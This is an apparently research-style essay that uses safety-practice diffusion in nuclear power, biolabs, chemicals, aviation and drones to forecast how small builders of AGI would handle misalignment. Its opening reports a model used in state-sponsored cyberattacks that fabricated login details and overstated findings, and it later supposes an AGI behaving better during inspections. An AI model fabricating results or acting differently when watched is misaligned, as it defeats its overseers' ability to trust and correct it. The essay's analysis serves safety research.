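In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A criminal gang would soon learn to do the same, because false results waste its time. But it wouldn't learn whether the system has aims of its own by checking whether a password works, and none of these reports describes criminals testing for that.

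Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in 2025 that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI. Europol was concerned about the threat to the public, but gang leaders would have just as much reason to worry, because AI could replace them.

For now, criminals' carelessness about misalignment can do only limited damage because they use models built by others, which usually keep at least some of their developers' safety training. That protection would be much weaker if criminals heavily retrained an AGI or stole one before its developer had finished making it safe.

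### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows that a state can understand a hazard and still fail to contain it. The programme employed thousands of people, including many scientists, and continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of about 1.2 million people, accidentally released anthrax into the air, killing at least 66 people. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

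Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers removed a clogged filter and left a note, but that nobody recorded the removal in the official log, so the next shift started work without the filter. Alibek heard the story from colleagues, so the details are uncertain.

The organisation's scientists knew what anthrax did, and its use of filters shows that it believed the danger was real. If Alibek's account is right, the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it that day. Officials higher up had shown a lack of restraint by choosing to do this work in a large city.

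Secrecy then made the harm worse and the lesson harder to learn. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. Local doctors treated patients without knowing the source of the disease. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes for years, and these later helped to establish that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The programme survived the accident and, according to Alibek, moved production to a new plant in Kazakhstan.

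An AGI programme run this way might have excellent alignment researchers and still lose control of its system because the night shift didn't know which safeguard was off. It would also have a problem that the Soviet anthrax programme did not, because an AGI might behave better during inspections than at other times.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalypse. It recruited science graduates, tried to make biological and chemical weapons, and in March 1995 released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 Center for a New American Security study. They found that repeated accidents didn't deter the group.

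Some of these accidents hurt people the leaders valued. In 1993, the group poisoned its own security chief, who nearly died, during a failed attempt to assassinate the head of a rival religious organisation. The next year, leaks at its chemical plant made workers ill. These were early, visible failures that harmed the group itself, the kind that ought to make a builder careful.

Aum had its own doctors and kept antidotes for members who handled the poison, but it responded to the injuries by trying to protect its members better, never by stopping the work. It had gaps in its knowledge, and its biological attacks failed, but after the poisonings its members must have known the chemicals were dangerous, and the group still lacked restraint. Asahara's followers regarded his authority as divine, and the group had murdered members who tried to leave or help others leave, so an engineer with doubts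 had nobody to raise them with.

Most criminal gangs are less fanatical than Aum and want to live to spend their money, so Aum is a poor guide to the typical gang. It is more relevant to the rare builder who thinks some cause justifies almost any risk. Such a builder might be well aware of misalignment and accept a few dangerous failures as necessary for success.

Aum was much more afraid of the police. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near one of its sites, and the group hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. In March it learned that a police raid was coming, so it rushed to make a new batch and attacked the Tokyo subway with it, hoping to disrupt the investigation.

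## Did safety practices reach later adopters of nuclear and biological technology?

Sverdlovsk and Aum Shinrikyo are well known because they went wrong, so they probably make later adopters of dangerous technology look worse than most of them are. Nuclear power is a fairer sample. Most countries that run reactors started after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and almost all of their operators now let engineers from other companies inspect their plants. For this forecast, it matters whether somebody persuaded the operators to accept these inspections or whether they could hardly have run a reactor without them.

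### Three Mile Island and the American operators

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered little damage. An engineer at the company that designed it urged colleagues to warn other customers, but the warning never reached those customers. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same company. That reactor was running at nearly full power, and part of its core melted.

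President Carter's commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter regulation. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Since then, every organisation that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

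The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. About 20 people visit each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that visit only. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site and then write a report. INPO sends useful lessons to the other plants without naming the site, a step missing after Davis-Besse.

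INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, its president reads out all the grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a plant graded 5 has to shut down.

Chief executives care about their rivals' plants partly because they may have to pay for an accident there. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability cover, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells it. This insurer, which the utilities own together, charges plants with good INPO grades less and expects its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equally good oversight.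 No utility has tried the alternative, and one that left INPO could lose its insurance and with it the right to run its reactors.

From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO followed up with more visits, meetings and letters, but the plant still hadn't fixed the problems when the NRC ordered it to shut. An industry panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The National Commission treats this as the moment when INPO showed its power, but the order of events suggests that peer pressure wasn't enough without the regulator.

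American plants became much safer. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, and by 2007 most had none. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates both fell by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO.

### Chernobyl and the world's operators

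An accident at a plant near Leningrad in 1975 exposed a flaw in the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, but the Soviet authorities did not tell the operators at other plants.

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 review of Chernobyl. Their later report, *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety gets, as an overriding priority, the attention its significance warrants. The advisers stressed that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. They also expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so they added a long list of questions for self-examination. An AI start-up with a copied safety framework might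 give the same reply.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Its former chief executive Ingemar Engkvist said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that all commercial nuclear operators are members. Teams from other members visit a plant about every four years and have completed more than 1,000 reviews. More than 400 reactors now also send in data every quarter on about 60 indicators, such as repair backlogs, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

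The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has less power over its members than the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has over its own, because no world regulator backs WANO and no single insurer covers all the plants. WANO also keeps its reviews strictly confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but leaves outsiders unable to tell which operators act on its advice.

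### Did newer nuclear countries catch up?

Newcomers to nuclear power get a lot of help before their reactors start. Experts from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) made 159 visits to 53 new reactors over eight years, an average of three per reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO urges early membership for SMR projects*. They also review each plant a few months before it loads fuel. The United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear power until 2020, acquired safety practices along with the four reactors it bought from South Korea, and had support from the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from construction onwards.

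China is the most important case, with 59 reactors running by October 2025. *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, by Lam, Cheung and colleagues, reviewed the country's record up to about 2018 and found no event above level 1 on the international 0-to-7 scale. Most Chinese reactors date from after 1990, so they have newer designs than most of the world's. But China's institutions had caught up more slowly than its equipment. The review also found overlapping authorities, too few safety professionals, little transparency and a weak safety culture.

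More recent evidence barely changes that judgement. *Role in global nuclear power continues to grow* (Zheng, 2025) cites a Chinese official who says that 43.18% of the world's highest-rated reactors are probably Chinese, but the article appeared in a state newspaper and doesn't name the rating. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) reports that China, Japan and South Korea all take part in WANO's reviews but apply its practices unevenly. Members disclose so little about the reviews that researchers struggle to connect the reviews with results.

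Iran has stayed partly outside the international nuclear safety system. TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011) quoted an IAEA official as saying that Iran would be the only country running a nuclear power plant without belonging to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which governments review one another's safety. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* still listed Iran as a non-party in February 2026. But Iran depended on Russia to build the plant and supply its fuel, so it never ran a reactor entirely independently.

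The worst reactor accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, all happened in countries that had run reactors for more than 20 years, so inexperience doesn't explain them. Fukushima's owner also belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Newcomers have had fewer years in which an accident could happen, but nothing in their record suggests they ignored what the first countries had learned.

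The evidence is less reassuring for small, cheap reactors, which Budnitz, Rogner and Shihab-Eldin note that many countries without nuclear power are considering. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO's Jeff Place says the organisation has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which make microreactors. Some developers are seeking approval from the Department of Energy instead of an ordinary NRC licence, and INPO has not decided what to do about them. Others worry about revealing their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements. Every American operator joined INPO within a year of its founding, but it is finding it harder to reach companies whose product is small, new and competitive, which are the ones that most resemble builders of cheap AGI.

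### Waltz against Sagan

A state with nuclear weapons has no customers to reassure and no insurer to satisfy, so the spread of these weapons is the closest precedent for the forecast. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that new nuclear states would be careful. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, counted seven nuclear states in the first 35 years, including India and Israel, and expected others to join slowly. He argued roughly as follows:

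1. A state that starts a nuclear war risks losing far more than it could gain.
2. Anyone can see this, because the destruction would be quick and obvious.
3. Even a weak or reckless government will therefore handle its weapons and its enemies with care.

Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons make states cautious, especially weak ones, and that governments struggling to keep political control are the least likely to start a weapons programme, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog for specialists. Like the guest in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat, Waltz expected people to avoid a catastrophe they themselves would suffer.

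Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that this confuses what rational states should do with what real ones will do. Waltz and Sagan set out both positions in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan points out that armed forces and bureaucracies control the weapons directly, while political leaders control them only at a distance. Organisations follow routines that nobody designed for a crisis, protect their own interests and hide their mistakes. New nuclear states also tend to build in secret, so fewer people can question how the weapons are stored and guarded. These states may also have less time to learn than the superpowers had.

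His best evidence comes from the United States, an experienced nuclear power. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the air force went ahead with a scheduled test launch from a base in California where other missiles were ready for war. At a base in Montana, staff gave themselves the ability to launch missiles without the usual outside control. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. No newer nuclear state has published a comparable list, which could mean fewer accidents or more secrecy.

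The conduct of newer nuclear states partly supports both Waltz and Sagan. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. The war that followed killed around a thousand people. It counts against Waltz's view that small nuclear states have excellent reasons to avoid any fighting, though both governments kept it limited. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, the kind of accident Sagan predicted, and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan decided not to fire back, which is the kind of caution Waltz predicted.

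Some later nuclear states also chose safer arrangements than the superpowers. South Africa stored its few bombs in parts before giving them up, and outside experts long believed that India and Pakistan kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. But the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years, which suggests that Pakistan did not control its technology tightly.

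Arms Control Wonk calls the Sagan-Waltz debate over nuclear proliferation an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The record so far is weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems. The nine nuclear states have together held these weapons for roughly 500 years without a publicly known accidental nuclear explosion. Even if each state had a 0.2% chance of one each year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. Fifty AGI builders would accumulate 500 years in a decade, and at the same yearly risk they would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea account for less than a third of the nuclear record, so it is even weaker evidence about newcomers.

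Waltz's argument is also weaker for AGI than for bombs. Hiroshima showed that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but a builder can easily doubt that misalignment is a danger at all. Waltz also preferred gradual spread to rapid spread. Nuclear weapons did spread gradually, with only two more nuclear states today than in 1981, mainly because bomb material is so hard to make. If somebody published an AGI's parameters, it could spread to more new builders than that in a month.

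Sagan's argument applies more directly, at least to armies and intelligence agencies, because it does not depend on anyone disbelieving the danger. It applies less well to hobbyists, who have no bureaucracy to hide mistakes from.

### Sharing the locks

If newcomers are accident-prone, the first nuclear states have a selfish reason to help them. The obvious safeguard to share was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and American officials soon described the idea openly, hoping the Soviet Union would copy it.

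Later offers were less generous. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of September 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, on things like training, fences and detection equipment. The United States withheld its most advanced locks, partly because sharing them might reveal how American weapons work. Pakistani officials also feared that a foreign lock might contain a hidden off switch.

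In a 2024 article, Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that these decisions depended largely on how complex the technology was. A government can explain the idea of a simple lock in a speech, but sharing a lock built deep into a modern warhead requires long contact between weapon designers, which rivals don't trust each other enough to allow.

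Even a trusted ally may decline safety technology. Britain worked more closely with American weapon designers than any other country did, and it had the money, experience and access to the technology to fit coded locks to its nuclear weapons. It went without them for more than 30 years. One reason was that the Royal Navy took offence at the implication that its officers might disobey orders. Until 1998, according to the BBC, the Royal Air Force armed some of its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock.

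Some AI safety tools are as easy to share as a simple lock for a nuclear weapon. A developer can send a test for deception as a file, and a builder who suspects a hidden switch can read the code to check. Alignment training, like the safety features of a modern warhead, is harder to share, because the developer would have to reveal how it makes its models capable.

### Asilomar and the power of a paymaster

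Biologists are often credited with handling the risks of a new technology well. In 1974, leading scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into formal guidelines 16 months later, in June 1976.

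The pause held as far as anyone knows, and it relied on persuasion. Only a few hundred specialists, who knew one another, had to be persuaded, and they were giving up months of work rather than their careers. The guidelines could be enforced through funding, because most American biologists depended on NIH money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and he lost research grants as a result.

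NIH had no such power over companies, and bills to extend the rules to them failed in Congress. Most biotechnology firms said they would comply anyway. They had good reasons to, since a scandal might have revived the bills, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where several firms wanted to work, made the guidelines compulsory in 1977. There is no reliable count of how many firms fully complied.

Compliance also became easier, because NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as the feared accidents failed to occur. Asilomar therefore does not show whether an industry would follow burdensome safety rules for decades. It also did not restrain people working in secret, and the Soviet weapons programme took up genetic engineering during the same years.

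### Amateurs, and the companies that sell them DNA

By about 2010 hobbyists were doing simple genetic engineering in shared workshops. In 2011 amateur groups from Europe and North America held meetings and wrote two short codes of ethics, which call for safety, openness and peaceful purposes. They did this within about three years of the movement's start, and no accident had prompted them, so hobbyists can adopt a safety norm on their own.

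It is much less clear whether the codes changed what anyone did. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, surveyed 305 amateur biologists in 2013 and found that only 8% worked exclusively at home. The rest used shared spaces at least some of the time, where other people could see their work and a manager could turn them away. But the respondents chose to take part, and the survey didn't measure compliance with the codes. In 2017 a few self-described biohackers injected themselves with home-made gene treatments in public. Regulators warned against this, and many other amateurs deplored it.

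Someone retraining an AGI needs no shared bench. They can work alone, and if a forum objects they can use another one.

Amateurs and professionals both buy DNA from specialist companies, so a small number of sellers have a chance to stop dangerous orders. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both customers and the sequences they request. The US government issued voluntary guidance a year later. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, a high share for a precaution that costs money and that most of them adopted without a legal requirement.

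The remaining 20% matters more than its size suggests, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Checks can also fail. In 2023 MIT researchers, with FBI approval, placed orders to test the screening, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Buyers could eventually bypass suppliers by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

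DNA screening therefore became common but not thorough, and it worked as well as it did because customers couldn't easily make their own DNA. For AGI, the websites that host open-weight models and the companies that rent out chips are partly equivalent to DNA suppliers.

### New high-containment laboratories

Laboratories that study the most dangerous germs work at biosafety level 4, with sealed rooms and air-supplied suits. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted 59 of these laboratories in 23 countries in 2021, including those planned or under construction, and 69 in 27 countries in 2023.

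Physical precautions spread with maximum-containment biological laboratories because a few specialist firms know how to build them. China's first such laboratory, in Wuhan, had a French design, and some of its staff trained in France and the United States. Oversight spread less well. In 2021 only about a quarter of the countries with these laboratories scored highly on an international index of biosafety and biosecurity, and only three had national policies on research that could be misused. No laboratory had yet signed up to a voluntary international standard for managing biological risks, published in 2019. Even for a two-year-old standard, that was a poor start in a field where the danger is widely accepted.

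Experienced countries also have gaps in oversight. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

Accidents have sometimes led to safety rules where earlier practices had not taken hold. In 2004 researchers at a virus institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the infection spread to nine people, one of whom died. China's government issued national rules for laboratories seven months later, in November. That response depended on doctors being able to identify the disease and trace it to its source. An AGI that caused harm on a stranger's computer might leave much less evidence of who had built it.

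### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He must have known about the norm against such births. An international summit in 2015 had called them irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, and Chinese guidelines had ruled them out since 2003. He had also co-written ethical principles for gene editing, which a journal published the week of his announcement.

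He Jiankui thought he was meeting a medical need and expected praise, so he resembles a later builder who has heard every warning and believes his own project is the exception. Several American scientists learned of his plans in advance, and some told him to stop, but none of them raised a public alarm. People who notice a friend retraining an AGI carelessly may be just as reluctant to speak out.

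After He Jiankui edited human embryos, his university soon dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. The court also found that his team had forged ethics documents. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov, who said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos, asked for official permission, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

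One known breach in the first few years is a good record for the norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, since many clinics had the skill to break it. But breaking it required embryos, a fertility clinic, willing parents and nine months of pregnancy, and it produced children whose existence was hard to hide. He Jiankui, who broke the norm, was also planning to announce the result. A careless AGI builder might need no such cooperation from others and might tell nobody.

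### What cheap AGI would lack

| Practice | Who carried it | Time to adoption | Known uptake | What backed it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO peer review | American utilities | 9 months after the accident | Every US operator | Licences and compulsory insurance |
| WANO peer review | Operators and their suppliers | 3 years after Chernobyl | All commercial operators, by its own account | National licences, few reactor suppliers |
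| Coded weapon locks | Governments and armed forces | Over 30 years without them on British bombs | Patchy | Nothing outside the state |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Biologists and NIH | 16 months after Asilomar | Grant-holders; companies unclear | Research money |
| Amateur biology codes | Volunteers | About 3 years | Unknown | Access to shared workshops |
| DNA-order screening | Large suppliers | Began in 2009 | About 80% of capacity | Few sellers |
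| Standard for biological risk management | Standards bodies | None after 2 years | No top-level laboratory by 2021 | Nothing |

Later adopters took up safety practices most where somebody could withhold something they needed, such as a licence, insurance, a grant or a reactor. Elsewhere, uptake was patchy or unmeasured. Seven cases can't prove a rule, and uptake may not have been low where it was unmeasured. The amateurs, for example, may well have been as careful as they promised.

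Persuasion still mattered, but mostly when it was aimed at the people who controlled access. Molecular biologists convinced NIH, which could then influence researchers who had not attended Asilomar. The utilities' chief executives convinced one another, and their insurer pressured any who wavered. An AI safety researcher with limited time would therefore do better to persuade a company that hosts models or rents out chips than to persuade builders one at a time.

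Such companies would lose their influence once an AGI could run on a home computer, and states could avoid that influence earlier by buying their own chips. A new nuclear country, by contrast, usually still has to buy its reactor from someone else.

Safety measures can spread faster with AGI than with reactors. The Emirates needed years of visits to learn what South Korean and American operators knew, whereas anyone who downloads a model gets its safety training immediately. But they can also undo that training in a weekend, and a utility can't remove a reactor's safety features that easily.

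## What happened in industries with many small producers?

Power reactors and laboratories for the most dangerous germs are few enough for inspectors to keep track of them all. Cheap AGI could have thousands of builders, many of them unknown to inspectors. In numbers, at least, it would be more like chemical manufacturing, private flying or software. Those industries also have enough accidents to make it easier to tell whether a safety practice worked.

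### Chemical companies and their shared reputation

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant, because most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical firm harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up a self-regulation scheme.

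That scheme, Responsible Care, began in October 1989. Every member of the main American trade association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes required certain procedures and specialist staff but set no limits on pollution. Firms assessed their own progress once a year, and in the scheme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute, the scheme had no backing from a regulator or insurer.

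In their 2000 study *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the scheme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

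Members started out dirtier than similar non-members and improved no faster. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

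King and Lenox blame free-riding. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on cleaning up a plant, and this improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $10 million in total. If 100 equal firms share that benefit, the firm that paid gets back only $100,000. A firm with a fifth of the market would get back $2 million, so it should clean up even if nobody else does. Larger and better-known firms did join more often. But joining cost much less than cleaning up, and it made good and bad firms look alike from outside, so heavy polluters had a particular reason to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, called adverse selection, alongside moral hazard, in which members make less effort once the group protects them.

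AI developers share a reputation too. If a start-up with a thousandth of the market caused an accident, it would bear very little of the damage to public trust in AI, and a hobbyist who publishes under a false name would bear none.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

Responsible Care looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could mislead. To correct for this, they used regulators' pressure over pollution, which pushed some firms into the scheme but shouldn't by itself change how often a plant has accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members,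 put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same starting point. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction. Over the same years, members' plants raised their toxic emissions by an estimated 16% relative to comparable plants.

A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks a firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the plant's fumes drift onto other people. Members therefore had a much stronger selfish reason to follow the advice on accidents than the advice on pollution. AGI builders would likewise be more willing to borrow tests for failures that cost them money than tests for failures that hurt strangers.

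King and Lenox suggested that the scheme needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the scheme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no statistically significant effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

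Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. But certifiers mainly check whether a firm has a management system, and a firm can have a good one on paper and still pollute. A certificate showing that an AGI developer has a safety committee and a testing procedure could be just as uninformative.

### Do small firms have more accidents?

King and Lenox found that larger chemical firms cut their emissions faster, which suggests that pollution control is cheaper per unit at larger scale. Their data don't cover the smallest plants, because those with fewer than ten full-time employees didn't have to report.

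John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND found in 2006 that the larger an American workplace was, the lower its death rate. Yet the smallest workplaces report fewer injuries per worker than medium-sized ones. Employers can leave an injury out of their records much more easily than a death, so small firms are probably under-reporting injuries rather than avoiding them. Small firms have higher death rates partly because many are in dangerous trades such as construction. But they also can't spread the cost of a safety officer over thousands of workers, and inspectors visit them less often.

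Small firms also learn less from their own experience. Suppose every worker has a one in 10,000 chance of dying at work each year. A company with 10,000 workers should expect one death a year, while a firm with ten should expect one in a thousand years. The small firm's owner could run it carelessly for a whole career without seeing a death. Similarly, if 1,000 builders each ran one AGI with a 1% chance of a serious failure, about ten would have a failure. The other 990 would learn about the danger only if somebody collected and published reports of those failures.

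### Airlines and private pilots

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents involving American airliners and private aircraft, and now publishes the causes it finds in a public database (NTSB, 2026). Even so, the two kinds of flying have very different safety records. American passenger and cargo airlines had 0.006 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours from 2001 to 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). General aviation, which is mostly private flying, had a rate of 0.61 in the year to September 2025, about 100 times as high, according to figures from the federal regulator (FAA, 2026).

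Single years can mislead because airline crashes are rare. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports no deaths on scheduled American airliners in 2024 and 300 aboard general aviation aircraft. In January 2025, a collision near Washington killed all 64 people on a PSA Airlines flight. The difference in deaths also reflects more than care, since private aircraft often have one engine and one pilot, and they take off and land more often for each hour in the air.

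Private pilots have a strong selfish reason to be careful, because they are on board. Their safety record suggests that wanting to survive is not enough, which weakens the guest's argument in Yudkowsky's 2021 chat. Airline pilots have a better record largely because others require more of them. In the United States, they generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience and must pass regular checks in a simulator. A private pilot can qualify after 40 hours and then needs only one review with an instructor every two years. An airline's dispatcher can also stop a flight in bad weather, whereas a private pilot who is impatient to get home decides alone.

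Some airline practices did spread to private flying. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), in which the FAA works with pilots' groups and manufacturers, copied the airlines' method of studying the most common causes of fatal accidents and recommending fixes. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) counts 46 recommendations, all voluntary. One is for an instrument that shows pilots how close the wing is to stalling, which the FAA has made easier to install. But people in private flying still learn slowly from accidents. One of the committee's leaders wrote in GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Spring 2026* (2026) that its analysis of trends relies on investigation data that are two years old.

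The voluntary approach has probably helped. The fatal accident rate in general aviation was 0.83 in fiscal 2017 and had fallen by about a quarter by fiscal 2025. GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 0.52 for fiscal 2026, as of late August. Nobody has shown how much of the fall came from the committee's work. The rate is still far above the airlines'.

One of the most successful measures required little of pilots and could help even those without strong views about risk. The regulator installed weather cameras at Alaskan airports and mountain passes so that pilots could check conditions before taking off. It credits the cameras with an 85% fall in weather-related accidents between 2007 and 2014, although it runs the programme and other changes may have contributed.

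Better aircraft design has also made airlines safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the fatal accident rate for the newest generation of airliners at 0.04 per million flights in 2025, about a third of the previous generation's. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, and part of the difference may be due to better pilot training at the airlines that can afford new aircraft.

Airlines have to pass a safety audit to join the International Air Transport Association (IATA). In 2025, its members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while other airlines had 3.09 (IATA, 2026). Well-run airlines are more likely to pass, so this doesn't prove that the audit makes airlines safer. But the audit does allow outsiders to infer something about an airline's safety from its membership. They could infer very little from a firm's membership of Responsible Care, because a dirty firm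 could join without cleaning up.

### Hobby drones

Drones brought thousands of new pilots into aviation who had never needed a licence. The American regulator began registering hobby drones in December 2015, after they had become popular. In May 2017 a court ruled that the regulator had no power to do so, but Congress restored the rule in December 2017. Since 2021 hobbyists have also had to take a free online safety test, but it corrects wrong answers, so nobody can fail.

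In September 2017, a hobbyist's drone hit an army helicopter near New York City. The helicopter landed safely with a piece of the drone inside it, and investigators used that piece to trace the owner, who hadn't known about the collision. He had flown the drone out of sight and relied on its app to warn him about restricted airspace. Without that piece, neither he nor anyone else would have learned from the mistake.

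Drone makers can also design around a rule. Hobbyists don't have to register a drone that weighs less than 250 grams, and in 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released one that weighed 249 grams. An AI developer could similarly keep the amount of computation used to train a model just below a legal threshold.

For years DJI's software stopped its drones from taking off in some restricted areas, which protected other aircraft even from drone owners who had never read the rules. In January 2025 the company replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, arguing that operators should be responsible for where they fly. Because the protection was built into the software, it reached nearly every customer, but one company could remove it with an update.

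### Volunteers who write software

Among these industries, open-source software, which anyone can read, change and share, most closely resembles open-weight AI. Volunteers write much of it, and banks, hospitals and governments depend on it. In a Linux Foundation (2020) survey, nearly 1,200 contributors reported spending an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security, or about 14 minutes for someone who contributes ten hours a week, and had little wish to spend more.

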